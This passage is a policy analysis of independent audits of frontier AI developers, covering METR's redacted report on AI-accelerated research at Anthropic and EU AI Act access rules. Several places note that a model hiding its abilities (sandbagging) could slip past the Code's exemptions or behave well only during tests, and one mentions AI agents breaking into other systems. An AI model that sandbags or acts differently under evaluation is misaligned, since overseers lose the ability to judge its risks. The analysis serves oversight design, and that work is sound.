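Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should not also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits:

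- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They learn about rivals' work mainly from what is public, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about safety standards. They gain less than company staff do from rapid development, so they would probably weigh speed against safety differently.
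- Everyone could see which evaluators do careful work and which go easy on the company.

METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to this ideal. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. METR's later report on Anthropic fell much further short, mainly because of what Anthropic removed.

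### What a company can control

Companies have agreed to different limits on their control over what evaluators publish. The table shows five kinds of control and the main terms of the 2026 agreements.

| Control | What the company can do | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop a report from appearing | Anthropic has no veto over METR; Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI |
| Redaction | Remove particular information | Anthropic may require narrow redactions from METR; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
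| Delay | Postpone publication | OpenAI may ask its assessors for a delay |
| Ban on unreleased models | Keep results about internal models out of public reports | Transluce may publish results only on models that OpenAI has released |
| Attestation | Decide whether to confirm what employees said | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's attestation before it can use what employees tell it |

Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. This is an important protection, but a company with a broad right to redact can still change what readers believe. Suppose an evaluator has five indicators of how much AI has sped up a company's research: 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 times. Their average is 2.0. If the company removes the two highest as commercially sensitive, the average falls to 1.6. The remaining numbers are all correct,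 but a reader relying on them would underestimate the speed-up. The evaluator can prevent this by publishing its overall conclusion, if readers trust it.

The outcome when a company does nothing also matters. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could disclose non-public evidence only after a company had approved it. Under a right to redact, the evaluator can publish whatever the company does not remove in time, so a slow or undecided company is less able to keep evidence secret.

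The ban on publishing results about internal models may keep the most important findings from the public. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some of the risks that evaluators study arise at that stage. If Transluce found serious deception in an internal model but not in the released ones, it would have to leave that result out of its public report, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still get the complete findings.

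The attestation clause covers things that Apollo Research learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff. If an employee said, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this officially before using it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal. The rule has a sensible reason, since employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team. But readers would learn little from a refusal, because OpenAI might refuse to confirm a claim that was false, that it couldn't check, or that was true but embarrassing.

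### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of how these controls work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

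Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more than METR had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR's conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic's records and on what Anthropic's staff told it.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about 2 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen in two periods:

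speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's main estimate from the index was a speed-up of 1.9, which would mean that scores that used to rise by 10 points a year now rise by 19. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

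The result also depends on the earlier period. If 10 points a year was unusually slow for Anthropic and 14 would have been normal, the speed-up would be only about 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because, in METR's view, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other changes added 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for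 a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", whereas under the arrangement it announced in October it can require only narrow redactions. METR started work two months before that announcement, so the assessment may have followed older terms. Later reports will show whether the new terms are narrower in practice.

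The redactions matter because the published benchmark analysis is compatible with almost no speed-up or with nearly a tripling. METR based its judgement partly on other evidence, much of which readers cannot see, and acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the redactions when discussing METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have even less evidence to check that finding against because it concerns the future.

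A dispute about Anthropic's own safety policy shows what is at stake. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

- Overall progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
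- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other resources.

Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The public evidence makes Cotra's view reasonable but can't settle the question, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below 2, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall progress.

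### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish defended the redactions for the same reasons White later gave the House of Commons committee, including the risk of helping other companies speed up. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report and was still assessing the trade-off.

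This defence is partly about safety. If a race between AI companies is dangerous, teaching competitors to go faster could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic also profits from keeping its lead, and the same redaction can serve both safety and profit. Like the trade-secret claim, the argument is stronger for research methods than for overall figures, and readers don't know how much of the missing evidence falls into each category.

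Anthropic's agreement with METR is some reassurance, because the company has seen all the evidence and could object. But it is not an independent check, because Anthropic supplied the data and an error in its records could have misled both organisations.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August 2026, gives a specific reason to want outsiders to see more. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

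The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it concealed how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned about the difference because METR had read the private version and had the right to publish its disagreement.

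### METR's earlier reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before. A review is narrower than the November assessment because the evaluator starts from an argument the company has already written. Readers can compare the company's published argument with the evaluator's criticisms, even if they cannot see all the evidence.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what would be withheld from the public. METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) included a section on the redactions for the public version.

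The most critical of these reviews appeared in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It made several objections to a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model:

- The sample was too small and the questions were not detailed enough.
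- The framing of the survey could have affected the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that staff find it hard to give accurate ones.
- Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Access to non-public material did not lead METR to defer to the company.

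Anthropic planned to change its report in response to METR's criticisms, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision. Otherwise, Anthropic could have corrected the report and left readers with criticisms that no longer seemed to apply. METR recommended that readers use the review of the original.

However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal tests, and says METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator may therefore endorse a conclusion without endorsing the decision to withhold evidence for it, and readers could easily confuse the two.

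METR's *Updates* also lists an October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. By November, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year. Regular reviews make it easier to notice when a company changes its argument or repeats a mistake.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also tell outsiders what a company has not agreed to disclose, but they risk losing their jobs. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three broke its rules for handling such information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

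OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing those rules. It can hardly let evaluators see sensitive material under agreed conditions if any employee may ignore those conditions. An outside organisation may also have weaker security than OpenAI and could leak the material despite good intentions.

The case for the researchers would depend on what they shared and why. Telling a safety organisation about a danger that managers were hiding would be much easier to defend than passing on technical secrets for convenience. Even then, they might have no legal protection, since US whistleblower immunity is narrow. An employer's accusation also doesn't prove that the researchers did what they are accused of.

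News of the dismissals came on 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees now have good reason to avoid informal conversations with evaluators. Evaluators therefore depend more on approved interviews and attestation, both of which OpenAI controls.

### Remedies for excessive redaction

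The simplest remedy is to let evaluators say when redactions have affected a report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These clauses place little burden on companies and prevent a heavily redacted report from looking complete.

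But readers who are warned that evidence is missing still don't know which way it points. An evaluator could help by giving two estimates, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything it saw. Readers can make a rough version of this comparison with METR's report, where the index gives about 1.9 and the overall judgement is about 2. The unpublished evidence may therefore not have changed the central estimate much, but it may have had more effect on METR's confidence in the estimate, or on its view of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

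Audit cards would make reports easier to compare. An audit card is a short standard form that an evaluator publishes with its findings, stating who did the work, who paid, what access the evaluator had and what the company could remove. A card for METR's assessment would list eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews, no direct use of unreleased models and the company's right to redact anything non-public. A card for Transluce's pilot would list six weeks of work, direct use of at least one internal model and a ban on publishing results about it. Transluce already plans to document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard. However, a card cannot replace missing evidence, and even a poor audit can have an accurate card.

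In an outside review of redactions, the company would explain what harm publishing each passage could do, the evaluator would explain why readers need it, and someone independent of both would read the passage in confidence and decide whether to publish it. The EU Court of Justice requires much the same procedure when a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision. METR has commented on redactions to Anthropic's reports, but it could not neutrally judge redactions to its own reports. The reviewer would need enough expertise to tell a valuable research method from a merely embarrassing result, and people with that expertise often work for AI companies.

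Redactions could also expire. A method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the redacted evidence then would let others check whether the evaluator had judged it well. Expiry would not suit information that stays dangerous, and the evidence would come out too late for decisions about current models.

Auditors could also give the full report to a body that can act on it without publishing it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will get Transluce's complete findings, may be able to deal with a problem quickly. A regulator or parliamentary committee would be more independent and could compare reports on several companies.

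The House of Commons committee is now seeking such access to METR's assessment. After Anthropic refused to supply the missing evidence, the committee's chair asked for the unredacted report on a confidential basis by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This is a good answer to Anthropic's stated worry about helping competitors. Anthropic could still object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few members and an expert adviser read the report in a secure room.

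## What third-party assessment does the EU AI Act require?

METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, whereas the EU AI Act gives public authorities the power to demand access. However, the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, but the Act does not require an outsider to do so. The expectation of outside evaluation comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

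The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is a product with a use, such as software that ranks job applicants, while a model is the trained network inside it, which many systems may share. Notified bodies assess systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In both cases the duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system or model on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this includes companies based outside the EU.

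### Which systems need a notified body

A high-risk system has to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Demonstrating that it does so is called conformity assessment. The EU AI Act's *Article 43* gives different routes for different kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Remote face recognition, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
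| Other sensitive uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration | The provider |
| Regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body |

European standards organisations write the official standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. If none exists for a biometric system, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, the provider has to use a notified body. Delays in writing standards therefore lead to more outside assessment of biometric systems, but not of the other uses in Annex III, where providers assess themselves either way.

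Self-assessment follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI of the EU AI Act, which does not require anyone outside the provider to see the data or the model. The provider checks its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product), examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

The argument for self-assessment is mostly practical. Annex III covers a great many products, and there may be too few qualified assessors for all of them. But a provider has an interest in passing its own product, and the people harmed by a bad hiring or credit system are usually not the provider's customers. The Act empowers the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to the rest of Annex III, according to *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Commission would have to consider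 how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies could handle the work.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements because the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
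|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A company that released a hiring tool in November 2027 and then did not change its design could avoid the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

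For regulated products, the Omnibus also requires the assessment to cover the provider's quality management system. Providers must accept periodic audits and let the notified body into the premises where they design and test the system. The earlier text applied only the rules on datasets, tests, access to the model and retraining. Notified bodies that already work under product-safety laws may also assess the AI requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

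Other changes limit outside assessment. If a product's own law would not require a notified body, the manufacturer does not need one just because the product contains high-risk AI as a safety component. Where that law allows self-assessment only for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also apply standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. Machinery no longer follows this route. The Commission will instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

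The AI Office now also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and appoints a notified body. Few systems are likely to qualify, because regulated products, the main group that needs these assessments, fall outside the rule for companies that build on their own models. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the job from a body that does it badly, which gives the body a reason to satisfy the Commission too.

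### How a notified body reaches the model

A notified body starts with documents and gets access to the model only as a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which gives the full procedure, the assessment proceeds as follows:

1. **Documentation.** The provider submits its technical documentation and an account of its quality management system. The notified body examines both.
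2. **Datasets.** Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for its task. It may work through a remote connection with security safeguards.
3. **Further tests.** The notified body can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.
4. **The model.** The notified body can ask for access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights. It must give reasons, show that the access is necessary, and have exhausted all other reasonable means.
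5. **Decision.** The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data was at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.

The notified body reviews later changes that could affect compliance and decides whether the system needs a new assessment. It may also run further tests during its periodic audits.

This order fits some of the evidence on how useful each kind of access is. In Anthropic's auditing game, training data helped auditors more than model internals did, and a notified body can get access to the data at the second step. The data and a good set of test images would probably be enough to detect bias in a face-recognition system.

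This order works much less well for detecting concealed behaviour. Fine-tuning was the most useful method in the sandbagging game. But a notified body that suspected sandbagging would first have to exhaust documents, data and ordinary tests, and then argue for access to the parameters. Annex VII also does not mention fine-tuning, so a provider might claim that permission to inspect the weights does not include permission to change them.

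Access to the model is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. A provider would struggle to use this to justify a blanket refusal, because the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosures that other laws require. The provider could more reasonably insist that access take place in a secure room or through a remote interface.

### What authorities can see afterwards

Market surveillance authorities in each member state can still inspect a self-assessed system once it is on sale, and can order it off the market if it is unsafe. Article 74 gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, and the European Commission's *Article 74* page notes that they can exercise their powers remotely.

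Source code is harder to obtain. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, an authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary to assess conformity, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

| Material | Notified body (Annex VII) | Market surveillance authority (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes |
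| Datasets | Full access where relevant and necessary | Full access where necessary |
| Source code | Not listed separately | Last resort |
| Trained model and parameters | Last resort | Not listed separately |

The difference in the last two rows matters because a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, not its source code. EU product-safety law gives authorities a more general power to demand technical information and access to embedded software. That power may cover weights, but Article 74 would be clearer if it mentioned them.

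Many systems run on another company's model, so the system's provider may not hold the information that the authority needs. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. If an authority still cannot get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under the provision reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office enforces access and passes on whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

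The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises itself. It can appoint outside auditors, enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. But it can inspect only premises in the EU, and much of what an auditor would want to see at OpenAI or Anthropic is in the United States.

### The duties on the most capable models

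Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for a language model with N weights, each of which it uses for every token, trained on D tokens, is:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion weights on the same data would take about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

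Providers above the threshold must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not require providers to use outside testers. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, mentions "internal or independent external testing".

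Companies that do not follow the Code of Practice must demonstrate compliance some other way. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter promise to bring in outside evaluators, which the article does not require.

### What the Code promises outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes adequate conditions for evaluation in Appendix 3.4. It covers these resources:

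- **Access to the model**, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- **Information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time**, for which at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods.
- **Support**, including computing power, staff and engineers who can fix faults in the tests.

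Appendix 3.4 covers all evaluation teams, including a company's own. Appendix 3.5 extends the same conditions to independent external evaluators, who must know the relevant risk, have experience testing models, follow security protocols and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. This protects private test questions through a promise, with no technical barrier to enforce it.

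A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this exemption for a given risk, the signatory must show that the new model creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless increases, and does not differ in any known way that would materially raise the risk. The exemption sensibly avoids repeated audits of minor updates, and it should not cover a model much more capable than its predecessors.

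However, the comparison depends partly on light benchmarks that the company runs itself. A model that hides its abilities would score low, and the low score could help exempt it from the outside tests meant to detect hidden abilities, although the Code does require a safety margin for measurement errors. The earlier model may also be a weak standard of comparison. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify, even if outsiders have never examined it in depth, provided there are no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

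The other exemption applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But an evaluator might decline because the company offers too little access or demands too much control over the report, and the Code does not say whether the search then counts as failed.

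The AI Office can check how companies use both exemptions. Each signatory must send it a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. The report must describe evaluators' access to the model and explain why the signatory chose them, or justify having none. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories also include the evaluators' own reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A restrictive agreement could therefore keep some findings from the regulator as well as the public.

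Signatories promise that after release they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A company may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This is a firmer limit than OpenAI's general right to ask its embedded assessors for a delay.

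### How much access is "appropriate"?

The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave companies a lot of discretion. The Code explains "appropriate" only in general terms, as whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues assign one of their access levels to each of these standards:

| Standard in the Code | Access level | What the evaluator could do |
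|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1 | Query several versions of the model and read its raw chain of thought |
| State of the art | AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities |
| More innovative methods | AL3 | Also read and alter activations, use gradients and study full internal reports |

An evaluator could use this unofficial mapping to challenge a company that offered ordinary query access and called it appropriate. But the Code's wording suggests a higher minimum in most cases. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and they also promise state-of-the-art evaluations. On that reading, AL2 would be the normal level for a powerful new model, and AL1 would suit only models whose risks are easy to exclude.

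Appendix 3.4 expressly lists activations and gradients, so AL3 is also less unusual than the label "more innovative" implies. A company could reply that the list applies only "as appropriate" and that the company has to consider the security risks of deeper access. The AI Office could settle much of this by specifying which tests need which access.

During the drafting, industry groups including CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objected that compulsory outside assessments were burdensome and went beyond the Act. They had a fair point about the text, since Article 55 does not mention outside assessors. Supporters of outside testing replied that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own model is dangerous, and the recital does treat external testing as a normal option. The Code is voluntary, which partly answers the objection, but a company that declines to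 sign has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is good enough, and the Commission may well judge that alternative against the Code.

### When the Commission evaluates a model itself

Article 91 of the Act empowers the Commission to request documents and other information from a provider, so it does not depend on evaluators whom companies choose. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model and its training.

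The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the stronger power to evaluate a model directly. The AI Office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model for either of two purposes:

- To check compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- To investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

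The Commission can appoint independent experts to assess a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, removes most of the doubt about whether weights are covered. The Commission may ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. Being able to inspect and modify that state would let evaluators read activations and steer the model. Access may include everything the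 provider's employees can see, and more.

Under the regulation, the Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. On paper, these rights are stronger than those OpenAI gave its four assessors, and the provider cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes the results.

Finding suitable experts may be harder than getting access, because the organisations with the most experience of studying unreleased models are likely to have to declare the most ties to providers. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically disqualify them,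 but both OpenAI and its competitors could object to their appointment.

The AI Office also needs enough experts on its own staff. In a statement published with the Code in 2025, the chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people and pay much more for technical talent. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

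### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

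After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient.

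These were requests for information, not demands for model access under Article 92. They could still lead to an evaluation, because inadequate answers are one of the legal grounds for one.

The cases may also expose a gap in the Act. It does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' testing, Constantin reports. The argument has some merit for the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, which was an unreleased prototype. It would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions are available there.

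Under a broad reading of the exemption, authorities could not examine models that a company uses internally before release, which are some of the models embedded evaluators most want to study. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risks throughout development, but this voluntary commitment cannot extend the Commission's legal powers.

### Who has to keep the secrets

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and others involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies these duties to the Commission's independent experts and lets the Commission dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

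An evaluator hired by a company under the Code is in a less certain position, because it arguably helps to apply the Act but works for the company rather than an authority. The Code relies on a separate promise to protect commercially confidential information. Contracts therefore still determine most of what matters to a private evaluator: what counts as confidential, who may redact the report, how long the company can delay it and what happens after a breach.

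The implementing regulation has a better procedure for disputed secrets in cases that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document or passage and to describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It may also disclose a real secret when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. This is close to the outside review of redactions that voluntary evaluations lack, except that the Commission both investigates the company and decides the dispute, subject to review by the EU Court of Justice.

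Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and its experts are bound by professional secrecy. They could therefore be allowed to disclose far less about a model than METR does, even with much greater access to it.

### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose a small company releases a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants, built on another company's general-purpose model. A large developer releases a new frontier model, one of the most capable available, in the same month and has signed the Code. The table shows who may see the internals of each:

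| Who | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | No role | No role |
| Evaluator chosen by the company | Optional | Expected under the Code, unless an exemption applies; may include activations and gradients |
| National authority | Documentation and datasets; source code as a last resort | Information through the AI Office, if needed to investigate a system built on the model |
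| AI Office and its experts | Little direct role, because another company made the underlying model | Unredacted Model Report, further information and, for an evaluation, access up to the weights |
| The public | No access to internals | Summaries of the company's safety reports where necessary |

If a rejected applicant complained that the tool marked women down, the national authority could examine the training data and compare the tool's scores for similar men and women, probably without the source code. If the fault seemed to come from the underlying model, and the authority could not get the information it needed, the AI Office could obtain it. A national equality body could also request the documentation through the authority.

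Checking a suspicion that the frontier model behaved well only during tests would require deeper access. The company's chosen evaluator could ask for the model's activations under the Code, but the company might reply that chains of thought were enough. The AI Office could ask the company for its internal test results. If it then opened an evaluation, it could have experts suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changed.

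The hiring tool would face an outside check earlier in New York City, under Local Law 144, than in the EU, where its provider could sell it before anyone outside the company had tested it.

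## How do sandbox regimes compare with the EU AI Act?

A company can also choose to involve a regulator early by applying to a regulatory sandbox. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a sandbox as a supervised space where companies test innovative products in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Governments set up sandboxes mainly to help new products get past rules that suited older ones. Sandboxes matter for auditing because a company that wants this help has to show officials something about its product, and it may do so more willingly than a company facing a compulsory inspection.

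### What happens in a regulatory sandbox

Schemes differ, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company applies, describing its product and often the rule that stands in its way.
2. The regulator and the company agree on a plan that covers what the company will test, for how long and with what safeguards.
3. The company runs the test under supervision, and the regulator can stop it.
4. In return, the company gets some legal relief, such as a temporary waiver of a rule or protection from fines.
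5. The regulator or the company reports on the results.

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for schemes that change or suspend a rule. It uses "advisory sandbox" for schemes that only give guidance within existing rules.

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. Proposals for AI audits sometimes use the word for a secure research environment, which protects a company's secrets without changing its legal duties. A regulatory sandbox eases or clarifies those duties and does not require anyone to examine the model's internals.

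### The AI Act's own sandboxes

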